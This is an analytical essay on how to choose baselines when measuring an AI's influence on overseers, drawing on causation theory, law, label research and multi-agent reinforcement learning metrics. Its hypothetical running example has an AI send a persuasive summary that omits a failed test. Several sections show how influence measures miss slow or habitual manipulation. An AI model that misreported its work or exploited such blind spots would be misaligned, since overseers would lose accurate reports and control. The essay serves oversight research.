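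Hitchcock and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern later built such a scale into structural causal models. They add a ranking of possible worlds by normality to the variables and equations. An event then counts as a cause only if one can undo the effect by changing that event in a world that is at least as normal as the actual one. For the flowers, let G be 1 if the gardener waters them and 0 if he doesn't, let Q be the same for the Queen, and let F be 1 if the flowers bloom. The equation is

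F := max(G, Q)

In the actual world all three variables are 0. Setting either G or Q to 1 makes the flowers bloom, so the equation doesn't distinguish the gardener from the Queen. The ranking does, because the normal or default value is 1 for G and 0 for Q. A world where the gardener waters is more normal than the actual one, and a world where the Queen waters is less normal, so only the first is admissible.

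### Do people judge this way?

Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard tested the idea with a story about a machine that breaks down because nobody oiled it. Oiling it is Janet's job. One group of 37 people read that Kate was Janet's backup, and another group of 28 read that nobody expected Kate to oil the machine. In both versions, the machine would have kept running if Kate had oiled it. In the first group, 92% said that Kate's failure to oil the machine caused the breakdown, compared with 21% in the second. Kate's duty made almost no difference to how people judged Janet's omission, which 95% and 96% of the two groups counted as a cause.

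These participants may have meant only that Kate was to blame. Hitchcock and Knobe therefore used a case with a norm but nobody to blame. A machine short-circuits if its red and black wires touch the battery at the same time. The black wire is supposed to touch the battery and the red wire isn't, but one day both do. On a scale from 1 to 7, people's average agreement that the red wire's touching the battery caused the short circuit was 4.9, compared with 2.7 for the black wire, a difference that blame can't explain. The study had 3,422 participants, and the 327 who were professional philosophers or had doctorates in philosophy showed the same pattern, with averages of 5.3 and 3.5.

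Hitchcock and Knobe think this habit is useful because it directs attention to what one should change. Moving the black wire would also prevent the short circuit, but the machine was designed with that wire in place, so moving it might disrupt something else.

A comparison chosen by norms is only as good as those norms. Suppose an AI's summary leaves out a failed test, and the overseer, who has no duty to rerun the tests, approves the change without doing so. Either of them could have prevented the approval, but judged against what is normal, only the AI's omission counts as the cause. A company that relies on this judgment alone may never consider requiring overseers to rerun the tests, which might be the cheaper and more reliable remedy.

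### What a careful person would have done

Courts also have to choose alternatives. Their usual test for factual causation is the "but-for" test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* defines the test as whether the victim would have suffered the harm but for the defendant's action. A law textbook's chapter, *Actual Causation*, defines it as whether the injury would have occurred but for the defendant's *breach of the duty of care*. These versions can differ because the first compares what the defendant did with doing nothing, while the second compares it with doing the same sort of thing carefully.

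In *Contrastive Causation in the Law*, Schaffer (2011) argues that the law implicitly relies on the second comparison. He would replace the usual formula with a more explicit one: if the defendant had acted lawfully, the plaintiff would have met a better fate. Lawful conduct is the baseline, and the better fate is the effect contrast. In negligence cases, lawful conduct means acting with the care the law requires, roughly what a careful person would have done in the defendant's place.

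The conduct used as the alternative need not be what the defendant would otherwise have done, or even something the defendant could have done. Broadbent (2009) mentions in *Fact and Law in the Causal Inquiry* that English law holds learner drivers to a duty they may be unable to meet. A standard of careful conduct for an AI could likewise be one the system cannot yet meet, and the system's influence relative to that standard would still be well defined.

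The law's treatment of omissions resembles McGrath's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people are usually not liable for failing to prevent a harm, but there are exceptions, including one for those who have undertaken to help. Barry's promise would bring him under that exception, while Carlos has made no promise. Legal scholars still disagree about whether this makes the omission a cause. Stark (2025), in *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation*, asks for a fuller explanation of why the law should recognise omissions as causes instead of treating them as a separate ground of responsibility.

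The shipping case *The Empire Jamaica* shows how much can depend on the comparison. The owners of a ship breached their duty by sending it to sea with an unlicensed pilot, who fell asleep, and the ship had a collision. The pilot was generally competent, and there was no reason to think that a licence would have kept him awake. The breach therefore made no difference compared with sending the ship out under a licensed pilot, and the court held that it did not cause the damage. If the comparison had been with keeping the ship in port, the breach would have made a difference, because the collision would not have happened.

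Schaffer uses the case to support his reading of the law. Broadbent agrees with the verdict but points out that the owners could also have acted lawfully by keeping the ship in port. Schaffer doesn't explain why the court should instead compare what happened with a voyage under a licensed pilot.

Broadbent proposes a rule for choosing what he calls the legally appropriate foil. A foil is a possible course of events in which the claimant escapes the harm. A breach counts as a cause only if it is a difference between what happened and an appropriate foil. A foil is appropriate only if the defendant merely meets the duty in it, without the foil specifying a way of meeting it that the law doesn't require. The claimants in *The Empire Jamaica* needed a foil in which the owners complied by keeping the ship in port, since that would have prevented the collision. But the owners had no duty to keep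 it there. They could have complied by hiring a licensed pilot, and the collision would probably still have happened. The claimants therefore had no appropriate foil, and they lost.

The same rule decides an invented case in which both parties are at fault. Jane is walking home on the pavement, so drunk that she breaches a duty to other road users. Richard's car swerves off the road and hits her. The but-for test counts both breaches as causes, since there would have been no accident if Jane had not been walking there drunk. Richard's lawyers would therefore want to compare what happened with a world in which Jane stayed off the street. But she could also have met her duty by drinking less and walking along the same stretch of pavement, where the car would still have hit her. Richard's duty was not to swerve, and if he had met it there would have been no accident, so on Broadbent's account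 only Richard's breach satisfies the condition.

In effect, Broadbent requires that every ordinary way of meeting the duty would have prevented the harm. When the alternatives lead to different outcomes, Northcott calls the causal claim ill-defined. Broadbent's rule decides such a case against the claimant, which suits a court where the claimant has to prove causation.

Using the word "ordinary" involves an unstated judgement, however. Richard could also have avoided a careless swerve by having a stroke five seconds earlier. Broadbent excludes such possibilities as gratuitous departures from the facts, but admits that it is hard to say exactly what makes one gratuitous. He adds, fairly, that the plain but-for test needs the same restriction.

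An AI's duties can also leave open several ways of complying. Suppose the company in the running example forbids its AI to promote its own work. The AI may send its usual test report or nothing, but sending the persuasive summary is a breach. Approval is more likely after the summary than after either permitted option, so the breach raised the chance of approval whichever way the AI might have complied. Broadbent's rule, carried over to probabilities, rejects the complaint that the summary kept second reviewers from seeing the change. The summary led to fewer escalations than silence would have, but the test report would have led to slightly fewer still.

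Schaffer and Broadbent both do more than describe what courts do. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, call it a fundamental requirement that the "wrongful aspect" of the defendant's conduct caused the injury, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that courts insist on this only occasionally and inconsistently. Broadbent says the law has no explicitly contrastive inquiry and offers his condition as an improvement.

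### Whether influence becomes a moral verdict

If the baseline is what the AI ought to have done, people who disagree about that will also disagree about how much the AI influenced its overseers. Something similar already happens with ordinary causal judgements. Hitchcock and Knobe cite an experiment in which pro-life and pro-choice participants read about acts intended to bring about the death of a fetus and reached different conclusions about causation. A measure of influence that varied in this way with the auditor's ethics would seem to be a moral judgement expressed as a number.

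Broadbent replies that the norm determines which question we ask, but the facts determine the answer. He adapts an example from the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré, in which a man's wife blames his stomach ache on the parsnips he had for dinner, and his doctor blames it on an ulcer. The wife wants to know why he is in pain tonight and not on other nights, while the doctor wants to know why he is in pain when other men who eat parsnips are not. Their interests differ, but neither can make an answer true by preferring it. Similarly, in court, the law would determine which foil is appropriate, but whether the breach made a difference would be a question of fact.

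The reply works well for the running example as long as the auditors state their baselines. One auditor thinks an AI owes its overseer a plain test report, and finds that the summary raised approval by 10 points. Another thinks the AI owes its overseer a list of flaws, and finds that the summary raised approval by 50 points. They disagree about the AI's duties, but each can accept the other's arithmetic and the table it is based on.

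This reply works less well when a figure is reported without its baseline. Suppose that the company changes its rule to allow persuasive summaries. Sending one is no longer a breach, so an influence figure that measures the effect of breaches falls to zero, even though the AI sends the same messages and the overseers approve just as many changes. A defender of the reply can rightly say that the question has changed, but a reader who sees "influence: 10 points" one year and "influence: 0" the next will think that the AI or its overseers have changed.

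The norm may also fail to select a single question. If an AI sends glowing summaries nine times in ten although a rule forbids them, a glowing summary is normal because it is frequent, and a test report is normal because the rule requires it. Hitchcock and Knobe think that people merge these two senses into one degree of normality, but they give no formula for it. They do discuss a case in which the two senses conflict. Professors and administrative assistants both regularly take pens from a receptionist's desk, though only the assistants are allowed to. One day a professor and an assistant take the last ones, and the receptionist has nothing to write with. People tended to agree that the professor caused the problem (5.2 on a scale from 1 to 7) and to disagree that the assistant did (2.8). The rule outweighed the frequency in this case, but it might not if everyone in a company ignored the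 rule.

A more serious difficulty, from Reiss's talk, is that norms can affect a causal judgement even after someone has fixed the contrasts. An assassin who shoots a man makes him die now rather than later, and a doctor who induces labour makes a child arrive now rather than later. Yet people say that the shot caused the man's death, but that the doctor only affected the timing of the birth. Reiss attributes the difference to values, since an early death is bad while an early birth is usually neither good nor bad. Norms therefore influence both which causal question people ask and whether they call the answer "causing", "preventing" or merely "changing".

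The same could happen with an AI whose message gets a change approved today instead of next week. If the change is good, people will probably say the AI sped up the approval. If it contains a security flaw, they may say the AI caused the approval, though it came a week early in both cases. An auditor can avoid some of this inconsistency by naming the baseline and the effect contrast and reporting the difference itself, without saying "sped up" or "caused".

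## Silence as the comparison

Silence is an ambiguous comparison, even though it seems to avoid disputes about what an AI ought to have said. An overseer may have no message because the company's AI assistant sent nothing about this change, or because the company has no assistant. The overseer reads the same code in both cases, but if there is an assistant, the overseer may wonder why it sent nothing, and the likely explanation can affect the decision.

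### A silent assistant and no assistant

In the running example, the probability of approval without a message was 0.50. This assumes that the overseer draws no conclusion from the lack of a message. Now suppose the assistant normally reports any defect it finds to the overseer, and the overseer knows this. The overseer will take silence to mean that the assistant found no defect, and the probability of approval after silence rises to, say, 0.75. If the probability of approval after the persuasive summary is still 0.80, the summary's measured influence falls from 30 percentage points to 5.

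A short calculation shows how good the assistant would have to be for its silence to have this effect. Suppose the overseer starts out thinking that the change is as likely to be sound as defective, and approves with a probability equal to their confidence that it is sound. The assistant reports two in three defective changes and never reports a sound one. Silence is then certain if the change is sound, and has a probability of 1/3 if it is defective. By Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis in the light of new evidence, the overseer's confidence after silence is

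0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/3) = 0.75

If the assistant caught nine out of ten defects, confidence after silence would be about 0.91, and the summary would appear to *lower* approval by 11 points.

An overseer can also treat silence as evidence against a change. The AI in the original example usually sends a test report, so an overseer might suspect that a missing report means a failed test. If approval after silence fell to 0.40 for this reason, the summary's measured influence would be 40 points.

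To keep these cases apart, the structural causal model needs another variable, K, for what the overseer believes about the assistant, including whether there is one. The equation for the decision becomes

D := f(S, M, K, U)

To represent a silent assistant, one sets M to "no message" and leaves K unchanged. To represent the absence of an assistant, one also sets K to "no assistant". Lewis's instruction to imagine the cause completely removed could mean either, depending on whether the cause is the summary or the assistant.

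Removing the AI from this example would also remove the code, since the AI wrote it. In a comparison with no assistant, the same code therefore has to come from somewhere else, without a message. Over a longer period, a company without an assistant might also give its reviewers more time or add a second reviewer, so the full effect of introducing the assistant could differ from the effect measured this way.

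If we leave those adjustments aside, the two comparisons add up:

(0.80 − 0.75) + (0.75 − 0.50) = 0.30

Sending the summary instead of staying silent adds 5 points to approval, and having a silent assistant instead of none adds 25. A company that reports only the 5 points leaves out most of the assistant's effect on its reviews. If the assistant notices a defect and stays silent, approval is 25 points higher than it would be with no assistant, but the assistant's measured influence relative to silence is zero because it did stay silent.

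The effect on escalation can disappear in the same way. Suppose the extra approvals after silence all come from changes the overseer would otherwise have escalated. Escalation after silence then falls from 0.40 to 0.15, the same as after the summary. The summary no longer seems to keep second reviewers from seeing changes, although escalation after the summary has not changed.

### Evidence that people draw conclusions from silence

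Research on warning labels can test this directly, because it can compare how people judge a headline without a warning when other headlines carry warnings and when none do. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 Americans 24 headlines, half of them false. A randomly chosen control group saw no warnings. The others saw the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the twelve false headlines. Compared with the control group, they rated the headlines with warnings as modestly less accurate and the headlines without warnings as somewhat more accurate.

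The control group is like an overseer with no assistant, and a headline without a warning in the other group is like a change an assistant has not mentioned. The researchers measured both effects relative to the control group. Comparing false headlines with and without warnings in the group that saw both would have added the two effects together and overstated how much a warning lowers belief in its own headline.

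Pennycook and colleagues had predicted the result from a Bayesian model in which a reader has beliefs about how often fact-checkers check a headline and how often they make mistakes. In a simple version, let p be the reader's initial confidence that the headline is true, c the chance that someone has checked it, and e the chance that a check gives the wrong answer. The reader's confidence on seeing no warning is then

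p(1 − ce) / [p(1 − ce) + (1 − p)(1 − c(1 − e))]

With p = 0.5 and e = 0.05, confidence rises only to 0.55 if the reader thinks fact-checkers cover a fifth of headlines, but to 0.80 if the reader thinks they cover four-fifths. The effect therefore requires no mistake in reasoning. It becomes a problem when readers overestimate how much fact-checkers cover, which is easy to do because producing false stories takes far less work than checking them.

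The model also implies a remedy, which is to label true headlines as well as false ones. An unlabelled headline would then be one that nobody has checked, whereas under false-only labelling it may also have passed a check. In a second experiment, 1,568 participants said which headlines they would consider sharing. Labelling some headlines "FALSE" again helped the unlabelled ones, but when other headlines were labelled "TRUE", this benefit disappeared and even slightly reversed. An AI assistant could likewise send "checked, no defects found" after a clean check. The overseer would then have no reason to take silence as good news, and approval after silence should move back towards 0.50.

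Telling overseers not to read too much into silence may not be enough. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes, in its review of earlier work, that the implied truth effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

People also treat a missing label as evidence about things the label doesn't cover. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, had 1,354 people judge news posts that paired true or false claims with human-made or AI-generated images. The labels showed only which images came from AI. They reduced belief in false claims paired with AI images, as lawmakers hope. But they also increased belief in false claims paired with human-made images and reduced belief in true claims paired with AI images. An earlier experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues used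 only misleading AI images, so it couldn't have detected either side effect.

An overseer could make the same mistake with an assistant that checks only for security flaws, by taking its silence to mean that the program also does what the customer asked. A warning can also go missing for technical reasons. Höltervennhoff and colleagues point out that taking a screenshot of an AI image removes the hidden data that some platforms use to label it, and an assistant's warning might similarly be lost if its software crashes.

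*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-generated message about a public policy. The researchers told some of them that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The message was about equally persuasive in all three groups. This isn't evidence against the implied truth effect, because the people without a label presumably had no reason to expect one, which made their situation closer to having no assistant than to having a silent one.

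Doctors have to interpret silence when they use computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on a scan. In 2004, Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues gave 20 readers of mammograms the software's output for 60 cases, half of them with cancer. They deliberately included many cancers that the software had failed to mark correctly. Another 19 readers judged the same cases without the software. Readers with the software detected fewer cancers on average, and the difference was greatest for the cancers it had failed to mark correctly. The researchers ran the two groups as separate studies and didn't assign readers at random, so some of the gap may come from differences between the readers. But the gap is what one would expect if readers took the absence of a mark as a sign that the tissue was healthy.

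### Removing the message at random

An overseer learns nothing about a case from a missing message if chance alone decides when it is missing. In a field trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers decided at random, case by case, whether a judge would see an algorithmic risk score for a person under arrest. The score is meant to predict whether the person, if released, will miss a court date or commit another crime. In an early analysis, Kosuke Imai and colleagues found that providing the score had little overall effect on judges' decisions. Eli Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues later found that it didn't make decisions about cash bail more accurate.

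Judges in the trial could know that the score existed, so the cases without it don't show what would happen in a world without the algorithm. Seeing many scores may change how a judge thinks about every case, and comparing cases with and without a score can't detect a change that affects both. But a judge who knows that the score is missing by chance has no reason to infer anything good or bad about the person from its absence.

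A company could do the same with code reviews, as long as its overseers knew about it. Suppose that it withholds the assistant's messages at random in half of all reviews, without telling overseers which half. A sound change still always leads to silence. A defective one now does so with a probability of 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3, and the overseer's confidence after silence is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3) = 0.60

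If the company also tells overseers which reviews are missing their messages by chance, confidence in those reviews returns to 0.50.

### Useful information counts as influence

Silence is a poor standard for how an AI should behave, even when the overseer learns nothing from it. In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Filan interviews Emmons, an AI researcher who helped write a mathematical definition of deception that compares an AI's policy with a reference policy. One case that Emmons and his co-authors considered when choosing the reference involves a person who doesn't know which name is on page 79 of a phone book. An AI that does nothing leaves this person with less accurate beliefs than an AI that reads the phone book aloud, but it would be strange to call the silent AI deceptive for that reason.

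There is a similar problem when doing nothing is the baseline. Reading the phone book aloud then counts as influence, because it changes what the person believes, even if every name is correct. Emmons and his co-authors dealt with this example partly by considering only the person's beliefs about how well the AI is doing its task, and partly by using a policy that does the task well as the baseline. Considering only relevant beliefs excludes the phone book, but reporting a failed test still counts as influence, because the failure is relevant and may change the overseer's decision more than anything else the AI could report.

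This becomes a practical problem if a company trains its AI to have little influence. Suppose it penalises each message m by the size of the change in approval relative to silence, in either direction:

penalty(m) = |P(approve | do(M = m)) − P(approve | do(M = no message))|

The penalties, in percentage points, depend on how overseers interpret silence:

| Message | Approval after silence is 0.50 | Approval after silence is 0.75 |
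|---|---|---|
| The AI's persuasive summary | 30 | 5 |
| The AI's usual test report | 20 | 5 |
| The reference assistant's list of flaws | 20 | 45 |
| No message | 0 | 0 |

Sending nothing always gets the lowest penalty. If overseers take silence as a clean result, the list of flaws gets a penalty nine times as large as the persuasive summary does, because overseers are already inclined to approve and the list changes their minds. A company that introduced this penalty to prevent manipulation would teach its AI not to correct an overseer's false impression.

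### Comparing a person's values with and without the AI

Similar problems arise when the outcome is what a person values rather than a single decision. One proposed measure of manipulation compares the values that a person would probably have under the AI's policy π with those they would probably have under a null policy π₀, in which the AI does nothing:

sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀))

Here V stands for the person's values, and "sim" measures how similar the two probability distributions are, from 0 if they don't overlap to 1 if they are identical. The closer the AI keeps the person's values to what they would be without its actions, the better it scores.

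The researcher who proposed this measure acknowledged that it discourages even a harmless conversation about the history of philosophy. Suppose a person has a 70% chance of ending up caring more about career than family if the AI does nothing, and a 50% chance after the conversation. If we measure similarity by how much the two distributions overlap, the score is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. The AI loses a fifth of its score, even if the person is glad to have thought the question through.

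A critic objected that the measure also discourages the AI from protecting people against manipulation by others. Suppose a propagandist would reduce the 70% chance to 10% unless the AI intervened. Under the null policy the propagandist succeeds, so the baseline is 10%. An AI that blocks the propaganda and keeps the chance at 70% scores 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, while one that doesn't intervene scores 1. The proposer agreed and added that the problem could be even worse. The AI couldn't safely give the person a tool for keeping propagandists out, and if the person was protected anyway, the AI might have a reason to manipulate them as the propagandist would have.

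The proposer suggested making the comparison much shorter. Every minute, the AI would have a one in 10³⁰ chance of freezing for that minute, and would otherwise act normally. The baseline is then what the person would value if the AI froze now, so the comparison branches off from actual events each minute instead of at the beginning. If the AI has built the person a secure refuge from propaganda, freezing for a minute hardly changes anything, because the refuge is still there. The critic had also asked what it would imply about the rest of the world if the AI never acted. A one-minute freeze mostly avoids that question, since the world has little time to react.

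The freeze allows an AI to offer lasting protection, but it also makes slow manipulation hard to detect. An AI that changed the person's chance of putting career first by 0.01 percentage points a minute would change it by 60 points over 100 hours of conversation, yet each comparison would show a difference of only 0.01 points. Adding up the differences would reveal the 60 points, but it would also count the philosophy conversation in full again, along with any protection that required the AI to block new propaganda every minute.

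Nor does the freeze separate a true warning from a false reassurance, since each can change an overseer's mind in less than a minute.

In a code review, the freeze compares the AI's summary with a silent assistant, not with no assistant. Suppose the AI freezes when it would have sent its summary, and the overseer decides before it resumes. The overseer would not suspect a one-in-10³⁰ event and would take the silence as a clean result, so the summary's measured influence would be 5 points rather than 30. Chance removes the message, as it removed the risk scores in Wisconsin, but the judges there could know about the random assignment, while the overseer does not know that the AI froze.

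## The AI's usual behaviour as the comparison

Doing nothing is not always a natural default. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) studied how to train an AI to do a task without needlessly disturbing its surroundings. One way is to penalise the AI for the difference it makes compared with doing nothing. But if the AI is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The crash would spill any coffee in the car anyway, so the AI would get no penalty for spilling it. They suggest following the road as a better default, but acknowledge that such a default is hard to define without referring to the particular task.

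Overseers can also come to depend on an AI continuing to act. If they expect a test report with every change, silence is unusual, and it is more natural to compare it with the AI sending the report.

A baseline of this kind is a default policy, which gives the probability that the AI would ordinarily send each message in such a situation. If the AI in the running example ordinarily sends its test report, the summary's influence relative to that default is 10 percentage points.

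Like "normal", "ordinarily" can refer to what the AI usually does or to what it is supposed to do, and researchers disagree about which of these a baseline should represent. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, take the baseline to be whatever happens by default, even if that is neither safe nor effective. They reason that the AI doesn't cause the default's bad outcomes. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, want the baseline to be safe. They suggest that experts could design a safe default for tasks such as driving, but add that this takes a lot of time and isn't always feasible.

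The argument that an AI doesn't cause the default outcomes is convincing when the default is doing nothing, but it fails when the default is the AI's own usual behaviour. An AI that misleads its overseer every day still causes the results, even if misleading the overseer has become normal for it.

### One message or the whole policy

An auditor can replace a single message with what the default policy would have produced, or replace the AI's whole policy with the default. If δ is the default policy, and δ(m) is the probability it gives to message m, the influence of sending the summary on one occasion is

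P(approve | do(M = summary)) − Σ δ(m) P(approve | do(M = m))

where the sum runs over all the messages the AI might send. If π is the AI's actual policy, the influence of the whole policy is

P(approve | π) − P(approve | δ)

Suppose the AI sends the persuasive summary in a fifth of reviews and the test report in the rest, and the default is to send the test report every time. The chance of approval is 0.80 with the summary and 0.70 with the test report, so each summary raises it by 10 percentage points. Approval under the AI's policy is 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.72, so the policy raises it by only 2 points over the default. Over 1,000 reviews, both figures give the same number of extra approvals, since 200 × 0.10 = 1,000 × 0.02 = 20.

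They agree only because the example assumes that an overseer reacts to a given message in the same way under either policy. Overseers who have noticed that the AI sometimes oversells its work may trust its test reports less. Suppose that approval after a test report is 0.70 with this AI, but would be 0.76 if the AI had only ever sent test reports. The policy then lowers approval by 4 points, from 0.76 to 0.72, even though each summary still raises it by 10 points compared with sending the same wary overseer a test report. Replacing the policy also changes what the overseer believes about the AI (the variable K in the structural causal model), whereas replacing one message does not.

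### Influence as a departure from the average

A well-known measure uses the AI's own policy as the default. It comes from research on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to get more reward. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) had several programs, or agents, play simple games together and gave them an extra reward for influencing one another. They hoped this would teach the agents to coordinate.

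One way to measure an agent's influence on another is to compare two sets of probabilities for the second agent's next action. The first is based on what the influencer actually did. The second averages the probabilities that would follow each action the influencer might have taken in the same situation, weighted by how likely it was to choose that action. The influence is the distance between the two sets.

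For an AI that sends message m to an overseer whose decision is D, the measure becomes

influence(m) = KL( P(D | do(M = m)) ‖ Σ π(m′) P(D | do(M = m′)) )

The sum includes the message the AI actually sent as well as the ones it might have sent. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q over the possible decisions d, it is

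KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(d) ln( P(d) / Q(d) )

The calculation divides each decision's probability under P by its probability under Q, takes the logarithm of the ratio, and averages these logarithms, weighting each by the decision's probability under P. The result is zero if P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. It doesn't show the direction of a change, so a message gets a positive score whether it makes approval more likely or less likely.

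The researchers tested the influence reward in two games. In one of them, Cleanup, agents must clean a river so that apples will grow. Agents get rewards for collecting apples but can't collect any while cleaning. The group's final reward was 89 with ordinary training and 190 when the researchers added the influence reward.

One influencer in Cleanup learned to signal with its movements. Other agents moved at random while they waited for apples, but this one moved only when it was going after an apple. A nearby agent that couldn't see the apple could therefore infer from the influencer's movement that there was one. When the influencer stood still, an agent cleaning the river could infer that no apples had appeared yet. Jaques and colleagues compare this to a binary code.

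In a second experiment, the agents could also send each other symbols. Agents that were influenced more tended to earn more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in the other game. This is some evidence that the symbols carried useful information. The researchers caution that the agents met repeatedly, so an agent that sent unreliable symbols would have lost its influence over time.

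### Why a constant message scores zero

The signalling agent had influence because its behaviour varied. If it had always moved or always stood still, the other agents could have learned nothing from it, and its score would have been zero. This way of scoring makes sense if the aim is to reward informative signals, but it is seriously flawed if the aim is to measure how much an AI influences its overseer.

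Suppose the AI in the running example sends the persuasive summary 90% of the time and nothing otherwise. To keep the arithmetic short, we can count only whether the overseer approves. Approval is 0.80 after the summary and 0.50 after silence, so the average is

0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.77

The score for sending the summary is

0.80 ln(0.80 / 0.77) + 0.20 ln(0.20 / 0.23) ≈ 0.003 nats

and the score for silence is

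0.50 ln(0.50 / 0.77) + 0.50 ln(0.50 / 0.23) ≈ 0.17 nats

By this measure the AI has over sixty times as much influence when it says nothing as when it sends a message that raises approval by 30 points. The reason is that the average is already mostly made up of the summary's own effect. The scores change with the AI's habits, even if the overseer's reactions stay the same:

| How often the AI sends the summary | Average approval | Score for the summary | Score for silence |
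|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.159 | 0.002 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.054 | 0.047 |
| 90% | 0.77 | 0.003 | 0.172 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0 | never sent |

This doesn't depend on the figures chosen. If the AI sends a message with probability π(m), the average probability of any decision is at least π(m) times its probability after that message. The ratio inside the logarithm is therefore at most 1/π(m), and the score is at most ln(1/π(m)). This maximum falls to zero as π(m) approaches 1. For a message sent 90% of the time, it is about 0.105 nats, even if the overseer approves every change that comes with the message and no others.

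Jaques and colleagues show that their score, averaged over the influencer's actions, is the mutual information between the influencer's actions and the other agent's. Mutual information is how much we learn about one of two things by knowing the other. If a message never varies, we learn nothing from it about how the overseer's decisions vary, so the mutual information is zero.

The paper describes the average as what the other agent would do if it took no account of the influencer. But the overseer here approves 50% of changes without a message and 77% on average, so the average already includes the effect of the AI's usual influence.

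A message can also score zero because it leads to the same approval as the AI's usual behaviour does on average. Suppose the AI sends the test report, the list of flaws or nothing, each equally often. Approval is 0.70 after the test report, 0.30 after the list of flaws and 0.50 after silence, so the average is 0.50. Silence therefore scores zero, although it lowers approval by 0.20 relative to the test report and raises it by 0.20 relative to the list of flaws.

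These blind spots would matter a great deal if a company penalised influence in training, the opposite of what the researchers did. An AI could avoid the penalty completely by always sending the persuasive summary or by always sending an honest test report, and the penalty would give it no reason to prefer one to the other.

### Choosing the alternatives without using the AI's habits

*MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a more recent method, also rewards agents for influencing their teammates, but it avoids the effect of habit by leaving the actual action out of the comparison. It keeps the situation and everyone else's current actions fixed and replaces only the influencer's current action with a valid alternative, normally 64 times. If a draw produces the action the agent really took, *MAGIC* draws again, provided another valid action is available.

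A learned model then predicts what would happen over the next few steps after the real action and after each replacement. From the second step onwards, all the agents follow their current policies, including the influencer. For a single teammate, the score before rescaling is

Σ w(h) × (average distance between the teammate's predicted state at step h after the real action and after each replacement)

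where the sum runs over the steps h, and the weights w(h) add up to 1. The score is zero only if none of the replacements would have changed the teammate's predicted state at any step that counts.

The same rule applies to the running example, with the difference in approval as the distance. If the AI sends the summary, and the alternatives are silence, the test report and the list of flaws, the score is (30 + 10 + 50) / 3 = 30 points, which happens to equal the figure for silence alone. The score does not depend on how often the AI sends the summary. Silence, the middling message, no longer scores zero either, because the method averages the distances instead of measuring the distance from an average. Silence differs by 20 points from both the test report and the list of flaws, so its score against those two is 20.

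The method needs a set of valid alternatives. In the StarCraft battles that Yu and colleagues used as a test, the rules of the game determine which actions a unit can take at any moment. No such list exists for messages to an overseer, so an auditor could still inflate the score by including garbled alternatives or shrink it by including rewordings of the same summary. The auditor still has to decide what the AI might reasonably have sent instead, but that decision no longer has to depend on how often the AI sends each alternative.

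Looking several steps ahead matters too, because an action may affect others only after a delay. The paper gives the example of an agent that steps aside during a chase. Its teammate makes the same next move it would have made anyway, but a few moves later the teammate is in a better position to catch the prey. A one-step comparison gives the agent no credit for this. On three StarCraft maps, agents trained with one-step scores won 82.5% of their battles on average, compared with 88.8% when the scores covered three steps.

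But the win rate fell to 68.2% with ten steps because errors in the model's predictions had built up. By then the predictions were no better than chance at telling actions with large effects from those with small ones. An auditor trying to predict how a summary sent today would affect an overseer's habits next year would probably have a worse version of this problem.

The method also multiplies each score by a number between 0 and 1, which is higher when the team is doing better than expected. Without this adjustment, the average win rate was 84.4%, evidently because agents were getting rewards for effects on their teammates that didn't help the team.

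### Where the two histories part

A comparison also needs a point at which the imagined history departs from the real one. This can be the start of deployment, where we ask what the overseer would do now if the AI had followed the default policy all along. It can also be the latest step, as in the proposal for a one-minute freeze, where only the latest action changes. Krakovna and colleagues call these the initial and stepwise modes.

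If an AI drives a car and its default is to do nothing, the initial mode may be harmless, since a parked car stays parked. The stepwise mode has the AI let go of the wheel in mid-journey. Lindner and colleagues point out that the initial mode also goes wrong if the AI takes over from a human driver on a highway, because the car is already moving when the AI's history begins.

For overseers, the bigger problem is that the stepwise mode, like the freeze, misses slow changes. Suppose the default is the test report, but the AI has sent a persuasive summary with every change since it was deployed 15 weeks ago. The summaries are pleasant to read, and the overseer has gradually stopped checking the code. As a result, approval has risen by 1 point a week, whatever message arrives:

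| | Approval after the summary | Approval after the test report |
|---|---|---|
| At deployment | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| After 15 weeks of summaries | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| After 15 weeks of test reports | not applicable | 0.70 |

The stepwise influence of today's summary is 95% − 85% = 10 points. Measured from deployment, the influence is 95% − 70% = 25 points. The other 15 points come from earlier summaries, which the stepwise comparison treats as background. An auditor who repeated the stepwise comparison every week would report 10 points each time, even as approval climbed from 80% to 95%.

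Both measures for game-playing agents have this limitation. Jaques and colleagues hold the other agent's memory fixed when they replace an action, so that earlier steps won't affect the result. Yu and colleagues start every comparison from the current state of the game. An agent that spent the first half of a game changing how its teammates respond would get no credit for that in the second half, although the scores for its earlier actions might reflect some of this influence.

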